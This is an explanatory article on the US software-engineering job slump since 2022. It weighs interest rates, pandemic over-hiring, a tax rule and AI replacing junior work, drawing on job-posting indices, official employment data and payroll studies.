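# Will demand for software engineers recover from the slump of the early 2020s?

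## What happened to software jobs between 2020 and 2026

Software engineers design, write and maintain computer programs. About 1.7 million people in the United States hold the job, officially called "software developer". Their median pay was $135,980 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers, according to *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that counts jobs and wages. Employers rushed to hire engineers in 2021, cut back sharply from 2022, and began advertising more jobs again in mid-2025.

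People disagree about whether the slump is cyclical, meaning it will reverse when the economy improves or interest rates fall, or structural, meaning it will not. Some blame higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring, some blame AI tools that do what junior engineers used to do, and others blame a glut of graduates and work moving abroad. Optimists expect cheaper software to create more work for engineers than it destroys.

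Part of the disagreement comes from people looking at different numbers, both of which are roughly right. Job advertisements crashed and then partly rebounded, while employment in official statistics grew fairly steadily.

### The boom and bust in job postings

The number people quote most often comes from Indeed, a job-search site that also collects vacancies from other websites. Every day Indeed publishes the number of open software development jobs as a percentage of the number on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic reached the US labour market. A reading of 80 therefore means a fifth fewer advertisements than on that date. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis makes the series public through its data service, FRED, as *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*. According to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Job Postings Tracker*, Indeed adjusts the figures for seasonal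 patterns, using those of 2017 to 2019, and sorts advertisements by job title, so a developer's job at a bank counts the same as one at Google.

The index more than doubled in two years, to a peak of 233.8 in early 2022. By 7 February 2025 it had fallen to 66.04. Its low was 61.1 on 17 May 2025, slightly below the worst week of the pandemic and 74 percent below the peak. The peak and the low come from Boot.dev's *Learning to Code in 2026*, whose author, Lane Wagner, sells programming courses and admits to wanting good news.

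The index then rebounded. It stood at 70.97 on 27 February 2026, according to FRED, and at 73.95 on 9 May, according to *Software Development Job Postings are going up in the last year*, in which b-man copied the figure from the FRED page. The October average was 79.4, and the latest reading that Boot.dev gave in mid-November was 81.6. That is a third above the bottom, 18 percent below the early 2020 level, and 65 percent below the peak.

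Software's swing was unusually large. The index of postings for all jobs peaked at roughly 160 in early 2022 and averaged 103.9 in October 2026, so American employers advertise slightly more jobs overall than before the pandemic, while software postings remain well below their pre-pandemic level. *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* compared sectors in February 2025 and found that only software postings had more than doubled in the boom, though banking came close. Software postings were down 34 percent from early 2020, compared with 19 percent for marketing, 8 percent for sales, and 7 percent for banking and finance. Construction postings were up 25 percent and accounting postings 24 percent.

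The index is probably reliable on the direction of postings, but a difference of a point or two is too small to base an argument on, because Indeed sometimes revises past figures. In mid-2026 Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, put software postings 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level, a reading of 72.5. That was slightly lower than the reading b-man had copied in May, perhaps because postings dipped in early summer or because Indeed revised the series.

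A bigger worry is that Indeed may miss many openings. Gergely, who writes the *Pragmatic Engineer* newsletter, found 663 Microsoft jobs on Indeed when Microsoft itself listed more than 1,000 containing the word "software", and had trouble finding several startup jobs there. Indeed's trend also differs from that of another source. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, used a tracker of openings at more than 9,000 tech companies worldwide and concluded in November 2026 that engineering demand had stalled, while Indeed's American index was climbing. Both findings can be true. Software publishers employ only about 10 percent of American developers, slightly fewer than finance and insurance do, so hiring at banks and manufacturers could rise while hiring at tech companies stays flat.

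There is also the question of what 100 means. It is the level of one day, and that day fell about ten years into what Gergely describes as a very strong market for tech jobs. Nothing guarantees that early 2020 was normal. (The 2022 peak is a much worse candidate for normal, and Wagner, who remembers eight-week React learners landing $80,000 jobs, says as much.)

### Developers are not programmers

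US statistics divide people who write software into several occupations. Most readers would take the names of two of these for synonyms, but employment in them has moved in opposite directions.

Software developers work out what a program must do, design it, and oversee its testing and maintenance. They often write the code too. Computer programmers, as defined in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*, "turn the designs created by software developers and engineers into instructions". The bureau says the duties overlap in some businesses. Developers outnumber programmers by about eighteen to one.

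The table gives the official counts and average pay. The May 2022 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023), and the May 2025 figures come from its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The May 2024 figures come from *Software Developers salary* and *Computer Programmers salary*, two web pages that republish the bureau's data.

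| | May 2022 | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers, jobs | 1,534,790 | 1,654,440 | 1,687,890 | +10% |
| Computer programmers, jobs | 132,740 | 109,870 | 92,230 | −31% |
| Software developers, mean pay | $132,930 | $144,570 | $148,100 | +11% |
| Computer programmers, mean pay | $102,790 | $103,640 | $105,170 | +2% |

America lost about 40,500 computer programming jobs in three years, nearly a third of the total (second row), but gained about 153,000 software developer jobs. A headline that reported only the loss would be badly misleading about the trade as a whole.

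Some of the lost programmer jobs may have been relabeled as developer jobs, since the bureau expects developers to take over more of the skilled programming tasks. CodeGuru's *Occupational Outlook for Programmers and Developers* reports 1,469,200 developers and testers in 2019, almost seven times the number of programmers. That implies more than 200,000 programmers, so the occupation shrank by roughly a third between 2019 and May 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

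The programmer figures still matter, though. If AI replaces writing code before it replaces design, we would expect to see the effect first in this small occupation, and its decline has sped up, from about 9 percent a year between 2022 and 2024 to 16 percent in the year to May 2025.

The bureau surveys employers twice a year and pools six rounds to make each estimate of developer jobs, so the May 2025 count rests partly on answers from as far back as November 2022. Pooling smooths out sudden changes, so the table might not show a bad year for developers. Other sources hint that there was one. Gergely cites data in which the number of software engineers fell in 2023 for the first time in twenty years, and Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025) reported that employment in tech and mathematical occupations fell slightly in 2024. The three-year comparison is more reliable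 than the one-year comparison because its first and last estimates share no survey rounds, assuming the bureau pooled the same way in 2022. The survey also leaves out the self-employed.

Software developers are still highly paid, but their pay has stopped growing faster than other workers' pay. Developers' mean pay rose 11 percent in the three years to May 2025, while the mean for all American workers rose 13 percent. In the last of those years, the developers' median rose 2.2 percent, from the $133,080 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded for May 2024, while the median for all workers rose 3 percent. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) estimates that advertised pay in software development was growing at a similar rate, 2.1 percent, at the end of 2025.

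### How hiring can halve while headcount grows

How can advertisements fall by almost three quarters while the number of developers goes up by a tenth? The two numbers measure different things.

A posting is an advertised opening. A hire is a person who joins a firm, and a separation is a person who leaves it, whether by quitting, retiring or losing the job. Headcount is the number of people a firm employs at a given moment, and it obeys simple arithmetic:

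headcount at the end = headcount at the start + hires − separations

Suppose a company starts a year with 1,000 engineers, hires 200 and loses 100. It ends the year with 1,100, an increase of 10 percent. The next year it halves its hiring to 100, but only 60 engineers leave because other companies have also cut back on hiring. Headcount still grows, by 3.6 percent to 1,140. Graduates applying to the company would find half as many openings as the year before, though the engineers already there would barely notice a change.

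Headcount grew in the second year only because fewer people left. If 100 had left, as in the first year, it would have stayed at 1,100.

Job postings are an even looser measure of hiring. A firm can fill ten positions from one advertisement, fill a position through a referral without advertising it, or leave an advertisement up with little intention of hiring anyone. The Indeed index is therefore a good early signal of employers' demand for workers, but a poor count of how many they hire.

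LinkedIn measures hiring by counting members who report a new employer in the month they start, and sets the average rate for 2016 at 1.0. According to LinkedIn figures that Boot.dev reproduces, the hiring rate for software engineers fell by more than half, from about 2 in late 2021 to 0.93 in December 2025. The rate for all American jobs was 0.94, so software engineers as a group faced about the same hiring market, relative to 2016, as the rest of the country. Hiring was weaker for entry-level engineers, at 0.78.

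### A country with few hires and few layoffs

Engineers looking for work in this period have had two problems, one of which is slow hiring across the American economy. Employers have been keeping the workers they have and hiring few new ones. Indeed Hiring Lab found that hiring in 2025 had slowed to rates last seen between 2010 and 2013, with layoffs still low. By spring 2026 it was calling this "low-hire, low-fire" pattern a possible new steady state. There were 0.9 openings for each unemployed person, compared with about 1.2 in 2019 and more than 2 in 2022, and only 2 percent of workers were quitting each month.

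In late 2026 the US job market looked somewhat better on some measures and no better on others. Employers had 7.7 million openings in October, the most since May 2024, according to Inside INdiana Business' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024* (2026). Unemployment fell from 4.3 percent in April to 4.0 percent in November. But payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), and hiring stalled. An unemployment rate of 4 percent is low by historical standards and means that people who have jobs mostly keep them, but it is a poor measure of how hard it is to get a first job.

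The information sector's layoff rate doubled in a year to 2.4 percent by spring 2026, the sharpest rise of any sector and an exception to the calm elsewhere. Indeed Hiring Lab attributed part of the rise to AI. The sector includes software publishers, but also film, broadcasting and telecommunications, and most developers work outside it.

The national freeze cannot fully explain the slump in software postings, because the index for software is more than 20 points below the index for all jobs, which is about 104.

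### AI exposure, and comparing before with after

Many studies of AI and jobs rely on an exposure score, which measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. Researchers often start with an official list of each occupation's tasks and have human raters or a language model judge whether an AI tool could do each task or greatly speed it up. If it could for seven tasks out of ten, the occupation scores 0.7. Other researchers use records of what people ask chatbots to do, and give high scores to the occupations whose tasks come up most.

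Software development scores near the top on most such lists. A high score is not a forecast of job losses, because if a tool halves the time a task takes, a firm might employ fewer people or order twice as much of the work.

To find out which, researchers usually compare more exposed with less exposed workers, before and after some date such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The method's name is difference-in-differences, and it comes down to two subtractions:

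estimated effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

If employment in exposed jobs rises from 100 to 102 while employment in less exposed jobs rises from 100 to 110, the estimate is 2 − 10 = −8. Economists would call this a relative decline of 8 points, even though employment in exposed jobs grew. Newspapers often leave out the word "relative", so readers think people lost their jobs.

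The comparison depends on an assumption known as parallel trends, which is that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Researchers can't check this directly because they can't observe the world without AI, but they can look at earlier years. If the groups moved together for a long time and separated only at the chosen date, the assumption looks reasonable. Even then, something else may have affected one group more at about the same time. Interest rates are the obvious candidate, since they began rising in March 2022.

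For software, the earlier years do not look parallel at all. Here is a crude version of the calculation with the Indeed index, using all postings as the comparison group and October 2026 as "after". (All postings stood at about 106 in spring 2025, working back from the yearly change that Indeed published.)

| "Before" date | Change in software postings | Change in all postings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
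| February 2020 | −21 | +4 | −25 |
| Early 2022 | −154 | −56 | −98 |
| May 2025 | +18 | −2 | +20 |

Every row uses the same series and end date, but the result ranges from a steep fall to a healthy gain depending on the start date. None of the three figures is an estimate of AI's effect. To estimate that, a careful study needs to choose a comparison group that had a similar boom, or compare workers within the same firm.

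Indeed Hiring Lab ran into the same problem when it plotted occupations by exposure. The more exposed occupations lost more postings between May 2022 and May 2026, but gained more between May 2025 and May 2026. Indeed warned that the comparison had no controls and that correlation is not causation. The reversal is a good reason to take that warning seriously, because the exposure score alone would seem to explain both the fall and the rise.

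### What would count as a recovery

People can disagree about whether the same market has recovered because "recovered" can mean three different things.

Software job postings have not returned to their early-2020 level, but they are rising. The index gained about 20 points in the 18 months from its low in May 2025 to mid-November 2026. At that pace it would reach 100, its early-2020 level, in early 2028, though this is a straight-line extrapolation and should not be read as a forecast. Most of the increase in postings has been in senior roles.

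Recovery might instead mean that total employment is growing as fast as it did before 2022. By the last official count, it was not. The number of developers and testers grew by between 5 and 6 percent a year from 2019 to May 2022, a period that includes the boom, and by 2.7 percent a year over the next three years. (The 2019 figure comes from a slightly broader official count, though the two counts differed by less than 2 percent in 2025.) The number of developers alone grew by 2 percent in the year to May 2025. The official series ends that month, when job postings were at their lowest, so it cannot yet show whether the rebound in postings has led to more jobs.

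Recovery in the third sense means that employment of the youngest developers is back to its level of late 2022. This sense is the furthest from being met. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, October 2026) reported a 20 percent fall in young developers' employment, along with the 15 percent rise in software listings. LinkedIn's figures for the end of 2025 are consistent with that fall. They show that hiring of software engineers overall had risen slightly towards the national rate, but entry-level hiring had not.

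## The view that interest rates and over-hiring caused the slump

Many engineers, and some economists, think the slump happened because software companies hired too many people while borrowing was cheap, then stopped hiring when it became expensive. If so, the slump is cyclical, and the arrival of AI during it was a coincidence.

Goedecke, a working engineer, attributes the slump to interest rates and over-hiring in *The good times in tech are over*. In the 2010s interest rates were close to zero, and investors put a lot of borrowed money into tech companies. The investors wanted growth more than profit, so companies hired constantly and let engineers work on projects that might never earn anything. Once rates reached about 5 percent, many of those projects were no longer worth the money. Goedecke thinks the pandemic made the boom bigger but that the market would have turned without it. In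 2025 Goedecke called the idea of AI taking engineers' jobs "pure fantasy", but allowed that it might happen later.

### Why software hiring should depend on interest rates

A company pays its engineers now and earns money from their work later, sometimes much later. To compare the two, it discounts the later money. A sum X that arrives in n years is worth X / (1 + r)^n today, where r is the yearly interest rate. Suppose $1 million of engineers' time would bring in $1.5 million ten years from now. At an interest rate of 1 percent, that income is worth $1.36 million today, so the project is worth doing. At 5 percent, it is worth $0.92 million, less than the engineers cost. A project that returned $1.1 million after one year would be worth doing at either rate. Higher rates therefore reduce the value of long-term projects the most, and software startups take on many of these.

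The textbook argument is that higher interest rates reduce investment by making it more expensive to finance. This may be the weakest argument for blaming interest rates for the slump. Ma and Zimmermann (2023), in *Monetary Policy and Innovation*, point out that earlier studies found only a limited effect on investment in physical assets. Research and development (R&D) might respond even less, because its results go out of date faster.

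Interest rates seem to matter more through their effect on customers and investors. Ma and Zimmermann studied changes in the Federal Reserve's rate between 1969 and 2007 that economic conditions did not explain. After an increase of one percentage point, venture capital investment fell by as much as 25 percent over the next one to three years, though the estimate is imprecise. R&D spending fell by 1 to 3 percent. Large public companies also filed fewer patents in important technologies. They presumably had the cash to keep investing, so the drop suggests that they expected weaker demand. Investors also put less money into early-stage startups. Many of these startups had nothing to sell yet, so this decline looks more like investors becoming less willing to take risks.

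Venture funding fell by about 30 percent a year after interest rates began rising in 2022, with declines in every major sector. But total American R&D kept growing, which is evidence against the view that higher rates sharply reduced software work in general. They could still have sharply reduced hiring, because a company can halve its hiring while its headcount still grows.

Companies can also easily postpone software projects. A shop has to keep buying stock, but it can put off its new app for a year without most customers noticing. Dismissing existing engineers does more harm, because they take their knowledge of the company's systems with them. The easiest way to save money is to stop hiring, which hurts people looking for their first job the most.

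The European Central Bank raised its rate from zero to 4.5 percent in 2022 and 2023, and European firms cut innovation spending by 20 percent on average, according to *Beyond the short run* (2025), a working paper based on firm-level data. The cuts lasted into the medium term. Innovation spending covers much more than software, but the finding is useful because the American tax rule described below cannot explain it.

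### The pandemic boom

In November 2022 Mark Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs at Meta, Facebook's owner. He told staff that he, like many people, had expected the pandemic's surge in online commerce to be "a permanent acceleration" and had increased Meta's investments significantly (Fortune, *Mark Zuckerberg takes the blame for failing to spot the post-pandemic downturn*, 2022). "I got this wrong," he wrote (DW, *Meta cuts 11,000 jobs, Mark Zuckerberg apologizes to staff*). He also blamed the economic downturn, stronger competition and a loss of advertising data.

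The Hustle (2022) noted that the heads of Shopify and Stripe, two companies that serve online shops, had already made much the same admission that year. In January 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced 12,000 layoffs. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that it had "hired for a different economic reality", according to TheWrap's *Google's Parent Company Alphabet to Lay Off 12,000*. These admissions are fairly believable because they embarrass the people making them, though it is more comfortable for executives to say that everyone misread the pandemic than to say that they ran their companies badly.

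Over-hiring can sharply reduce job openings for a while even if companies' long-term plans stay the same. Suppose a company with 1,000 engineers plans to add 100 a year for three years. If it adds all 300 in the first year, it reaches its target two years early, and for those two years it only needs to replace people who leave. In the fourth year, it resumes normal hiring.

Interest rates and over-hiring can explain two or three years of weak hiring, but they don't easily explain a slump this long. More than four years after the peak, software job postings were still below their early 2020 level. Laura Ullrich, director of economic research at Indeed Hiring Lab, told CIO Dive in late 2025 that overstaffing was partly to blame for the slump, and that AI did not cause it but "might be preventing it from recovering" as fast as it otherwise would.

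### Postings fell before ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet's *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) makes the most detailed case against blaming AI. Both authors are economists at Google, which sells AI tools and so has an interest in the answer. They were replying to a Stanford study of payroll records that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations after November 2022.

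Their main objection is about timing. They analysed more than 238 million American job postings from September 2019 to August 2025, collected by the data company Lightcast. Postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise, and fell sharply for months before ChatGPT came out.

Employment fell later than job postings. Iscenko and Curto Millet think a hiring freeze would produce this lag, since headcount then shrinks only as people leave.

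People who hold this view also doubt that companies could have replaced workers with AI so quickly. The Stanford study used software engineers and customer service workers as its two main examples, and almost half of the fall in young workers' employment in those occupations had happened by June 2023, only about seven months after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI did not let companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and it launched the version with corporate data protections that August. The models also often made things up. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large American businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI in the following six months.

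This is a good argument that AI didn't cause the first half of the fall, but a much weaker one for the second half, which came as the tools improved. The Census figure is also an average across all industries, and software companies probably adopted AI sooner than most.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that junior and senior postings in the most exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and that junior postings had stabilised sooner. If companies were using AI to do junior work, we would expect junior postings to fall further than senior ones. But Lightcast infers seniority from job titles and descriptions, so the comparison depends on how accurately these reflect seniority. Ullrich, looking at Indeed's data a few months later, thought it "very clear" that entry-level tech postings had fallen. Both findings can be true, because the Lightcast comparison covers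 all highly exposed occupations and Ullrich was talking about tech.

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that a rise in interest rates would hit AI-exposed occupations in particular because they are concentrated in industries that depend on cheap capital and economic confidence. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth work in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. A study that compares exposed with unexposed workers may therefore be comparing workers in rate-sensitive industries with everyone else.

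Exposed occupations also lost more job postings in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause. This shows that they are sensitive to economic shocks in general, but it can't show that they are sensitive to higher interest rates, because the Federal Reserve was cutting rates at the time.

### How a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

A hiring freeze that applies equally to all ages can still look as if it were aimed at young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For one year, employers hire nobody and lay nobody off. The table shows the effect with 100 workers at each age, assuming that the 65-year-olds retire at the end of the year.

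| Age group | Before the freeze | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 400 | 300 | −25% |
| 26–35 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 36–65 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| All | 4,400 | 4,300 | −2% |

After a year, the 25-year-olds have moved out of the youngest group and nobody has entered at 22, so the group has lost a quarter of its members (first row). Each older group has also lost its oldest members but gained as many from the group below. The occupation as a whole has shrunk by only 2 percent.

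The effect is larger when the age group is narrower. A group covering ages 22 to 31 would have lost a tenth of its members instead of a quarter. The Stanford study used ages 22 to 25, so its results were bound to be very sensitive to hiring.

The example is extreme, as its inventors admit. Real companies hire at all ages and kept hiring some graduates throughout the slump. Workers also age in the less exposed occupations that the Stanford study used for comparison, so ageing can explain the gap only if hiring fell further in the exposed ones. The Lightcast postings suggest that hiring did fall further there, but the example doesn't show why, since a freeze caused by AI would shrink the youngest group in the same way.

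### The tax on software development

A tax change also caused problems for American software companies in 2022. Until then, they could deduct engineers' pay from their taxable income in the year they paid it, as with other wages. A 2017 law changed Section 174 of the tax code so that, from 2022, companies had to spread deductions for research over five years, or fifteen if the work took place abroad. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, treats any spending on software development as research.

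The first year counts as half a year, so a company deducts 10 percent of the cost in the first year, 20 percent in each of the next four and 10 percent in the sixth. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* gives the example of a small company that takes in $1 million and spends all of it on engineers. The first row below is that example, and the other rows assume the same revenue and pay in each later year.

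| Year | Deduction | Taxable profit | Tax at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $189,000 |
| 2 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $147,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $105,000 |
| 4 | $700,000 | $300,000 | $63,000 |
| 5 | $900,000 | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| 6 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

Over five years, the company owes $525,000 in tax despite making no profit. It could borrow the money or lay off an engineer.

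The rule is a minor problem for a big company with plenty of cash, because the company still gets the deductions eventually. *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) gives the example of a company that spends $304 million on R&D. Its tax saving in the first year drops from $63.8 million to $6.4 million, but counting the later deductions at their present value, it loses only about $11 million, less than 4 percent of what it spent.

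Cowx and colleagues also measured the rule's effect by comparing companies with different financial years. Those whose year ended in December 2022 were already subject to the rule, while those whose year ended in September, October or November were not. Both groups faced the same economy and nearly the same interest rates. Across about 1,000 public companies, the rule raised the share of profits that affected companies paid in cash taxes by about 10 percentage points. Their R&D spending fell by 4.5 percent relative to the others, and by 11.6 percent among the most research-intensive companies.

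When Cowx and colleagues kept only the affected companies that had disclosed the change in their accounts, the estimated average effect was the same size but no longer statistically significant. The study covers a single year, and many companies had expected Congress to repeal the rule in time, so the longer-run effect might be larger. It measures total R&D spending rather than jobs, but wages make up half or more of that spending, so some effect on jobs is likely. *Bad breaks* (2025), a policy brief by the same three researchers, reports that companies did reduce the number of employees working on R&D, but gives no figure.

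Small companies complained the most. In a letter quoted in Thomson Reuters' *R&D expert*, a group of owners told Congress that many of them had "frozen hiring or suspended projects". The owners were lobbying for repeal, but their complaint fits the finding that companies short of cash cut R&D while others largely maintained it.

Quartz went much further, calling the rule a "hidden accelerant" of more than half a million tech layoffs and naming Microsoft and Meta among the companies affected. The study by Cowx and colleagues casts doubt on this, because it found that companies with easy access to money mostly cut share buybacks and capital spending instead. Gergely thinks the rule may have reduced hiring but was probably not the main cause of the decline, and blames the end of near-zero interest rates. This seems right, because a 4.5 percent cut in R&D could cause a much larger percentage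 fall in hiring but is too small to be the main cause of a 74 percent fall in postings.

Congress reversed the rule for domestic work in July 2025. Companies can again deduct the full cost at once for tax years beginning after 2024, according to the National Science Foundation's *Section 174 updates*. They can also claim their remaining postponed deductions over one or two years, and small businesses can apply the new rule back to 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025). Companies must still spread the cost of foreign work over fifteen years, which gives them a reason to hire in the United States.

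The evidence that the tax cut has increased hiring is thin. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Big Beautiful Success Story* (2025), which promotes the law, cites a staffing agency that saw demand for American developers rise by 15 to 20 percent within weeks. It also cites Turing Labs, a California startup that had considered hiring in Canada or Latin America but instead planned to add five engineers in the Bay Area. PYMNTS's *New Tax Deduction Encourages R&D Hiring in US* mentions an increase in advertisements for R&D jobs on the hiring site ZipRecruiter. Software postings on Indeed rose over the following year, but they had reached their low in May, seven weeks before the law was signed, so the tax cut can't account for all of the rise.

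### What this view predicts

If this view is right, software hiring should recover once interest rates are low again and companies have absorbed the engineers they hired too early. The excess should shrink over time as companies grow and employees leave, but venture funding needs lower rates to recover. Ma and Zimmermann found that rate cuts and increases have roughly equal and opposite effects, so an unexpected cut of one percentage point might raise venture investment by about a quarter over the next few years.

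Such a recovery would not necessarily return demand to its 2021 level, or even its 2019 level. Goedecke regards the 2010s as the strange period and writes as though it is over. Interest rates could fall a lot and still be well above zero.

Junior hiring should recover as well, since young workers usually suffer most when companies stop hiring. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds would probably take longer to recover. If employers in the ageing example went back to hiring the usual number of 22-year-olds after the one-year freeze, the missing workers would be 23, then 24, then 25. The 22-to-25 age group would stay a quarter below its old size until the gap had passed through it, four years after hiring returned to normal. Employers could fill the gap sooner by hiring older beginners. If they didn't, and hiring returned to normal at the end of 2026, young engineers' employment could stay low until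 about 2030 even if AI had replaced none of them. The number of young engineers hired each year would show the recovery much earlier.

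## The view that AI has replaced junior programming work

The main rival to the interest-rate explanation is that AI now does much of the work companies used to give junior engineers. On this view the loss of junior jobs is structural, because the tools will still exist when borrowing is cheap again.

On this view, companies can justify hiring beginners because their work helps to pay for the years they spend learning. A new graduate can fix small bugs, write tests and make routine changes that a senior engineer has described. If an AI tool can do the same tasks in minutes, those years become mostly a training expense, and the graduate may then leave for a competitor. The company can respond by no longer advertising junior jobs, without laying anyone off.

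*‘It’s not going away’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) argues that AI reaches junior tasks first because they need little experience, while senior workers have skills that are harder to write down. AI's score on software engineering benchmarks also rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024, according to figures cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026).

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Canaries*, the Stanford payroll study that the Google economists were answering. It first came out in August 2025, and a major revision followed in August 2026.

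### The payroll records

ADP, the largest American payroll company, handles payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a sample of its payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They kept only firms that appeared in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that firms joining or leaving ADP would not distort the trend.

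They then sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using scores based on GPT-4's ratings of each occupation's tasks. Software developers are in the most exposed fifth, along with accountants, receptionists and customer service representatives. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, plumbers and forklift drivers. Workers aged 22 to 25 stand in for juniors.

The sample is large and recent, and it records actual jobs rather than job postings. It is less representative of the country because it overrepresents big firms, manufacturers and people in exposed occupations. It also includes only firms that survived for five and a half years, which may be why their employment grew 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the national rate. Job titles were missing for about 30 percent of the sample, and the researchers filled in what they could from the same worker's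 earlier or later records.

### How far young workers have fallen behind

In July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20 percent below its late-2022 peak, according to ADP Research, the payroll company's economics arm. Employment of developers aged 26 to 30 was mostly flat, and employment of older developers had grown.

Taken alone, the drop in employment among young programmers fits the over-hiring explanation just as well, since any hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group most. But young people in other occupations exposed to AI fell behind too.

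Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. If each group had started with 100 workers, the exposed group would have ended with 89 and the less exposed group with 110. The exposed group was therefore 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace, which is the paper's headline figure. About half of this shortfall comes from growth in less exposed jobs. On the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

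By contrast, employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by 4 percent, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they see no economy-wide displacement of workers by AI.

To test whether the tech industry's troubles explain the result, the researchers removed all computer occupations. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths narrowed only from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points. Removing technology firms instead reduced it to 16.6 points. This is strong evidence that the pattern extends beyond software's boom and bust. It also means the headline figure reflects receptionists and accountants at least as much as programmers.

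### Fewer hires, little change in pay

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Workers became less likely to leave both exposed and less exposed jobs, and among young workers the drop was at least as large in the most exposed jobs as in the others. If companies had been firing juniors and giving their work to AI, we would expect the opposite.

A general hiring freeze could produce some of this gap. People in exposed jobs more often start work at 22 or later, after a degree, so a freeze reduces employment in that age group more in those jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this but find a similar divergence in occupations that need no degree, and among 18-to-21-year-olds. The difference in starting age probably makes the gap look larger but isn't its whole cause.

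The most direct evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, classifies conversations by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the chatbot. Pasting in a faulty program and asking for a repair counts as automation. Asking Claude to check the logic of a database query that the user wrote counts as complementary use. (The line between these is thin, particularly for programmers.)

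Young workers did worst in occupations with a high share of automation. When that share was one standard deviation higher, employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower, and the association weakened with age. Complementary use had no clear association with employment growth for young workers and a small positive one for workers over 40. The interest-rate explanation does not predict this pattern.

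The fall was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19 percent there. I would give this less weight if those states also have the most technology companies, which seems likely, because over-hiring would then produce the same geographic pattern.

The pay data are harder to reconcile with this view. If companies want fewer juniors, juniors' pay might be expected to fall, but growth in base pay differs little by age or exposure to AI. For a while, young developers' base pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers. Employers may be slow to cut starting salaries, or they may have stopped hiring their lowest-paid juniors, which would raise the average. The records also leave out bonuses and company shares, which are a large part of pay in software.

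### Why the published figures differ

Earlier versions of the paper gave 13 percent and then 16 percent. Those two figures come from a different calculation than the 19 percent, so the three together don't show a steady rise.

| Figure | Data up to | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | July 2025 | Regression that removes firm-wide changes |
| 16% | September 2025 | Regression that removes firm-wide changes |
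| 15% | July 2025 | Shortfall from keeping pace |
| 19% | June 2026 | Shortfall from keeping pace |

The regression compares young workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same firm in the same month. If a firm loses its funding and cuts every group by a tenth, none of that cut is attributed to exposure. The shortfall in the last two rows isn't adjusted in this way, so some of it may come from exposed workers happening to work at struggling firms. Only the rise from 15 to 19 percent compares figures calculated the same way.

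The researchers say they now prefer the shortfall because it requires no modelling choices. That is a fair reason, but the regression has also become less convincing. Its results depended more on which firms they included after they improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles. With the filters from the August 2025 release, the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth was about 11 percent before these changes and is now about 5 percent, which could easily be due to chance. For the next most exposed fifth, the estimated fall went from about 10 to about 12 percent and remained statistically significant.

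The weakened estimate is for the most exposed fifth, which includes software developers. This weakens the comparison within firms, which was the best answer to people who blame over-hiring. A looser filter that includes smaller firms gives a significant fall of about 7 percent for the same group. I think some effect within firms is still more likely than none, but it is probably well below the headline figure.

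### Education, earlier trends and national surveys

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision.

For software, the most serious alternative explanation is education. Occupations exposed to AI employ far more graduates, and graduates make up no more than 35 percent of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths halves, from 18 to 9 percentage points, in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018. In the main sample, it falls from 19 to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant.

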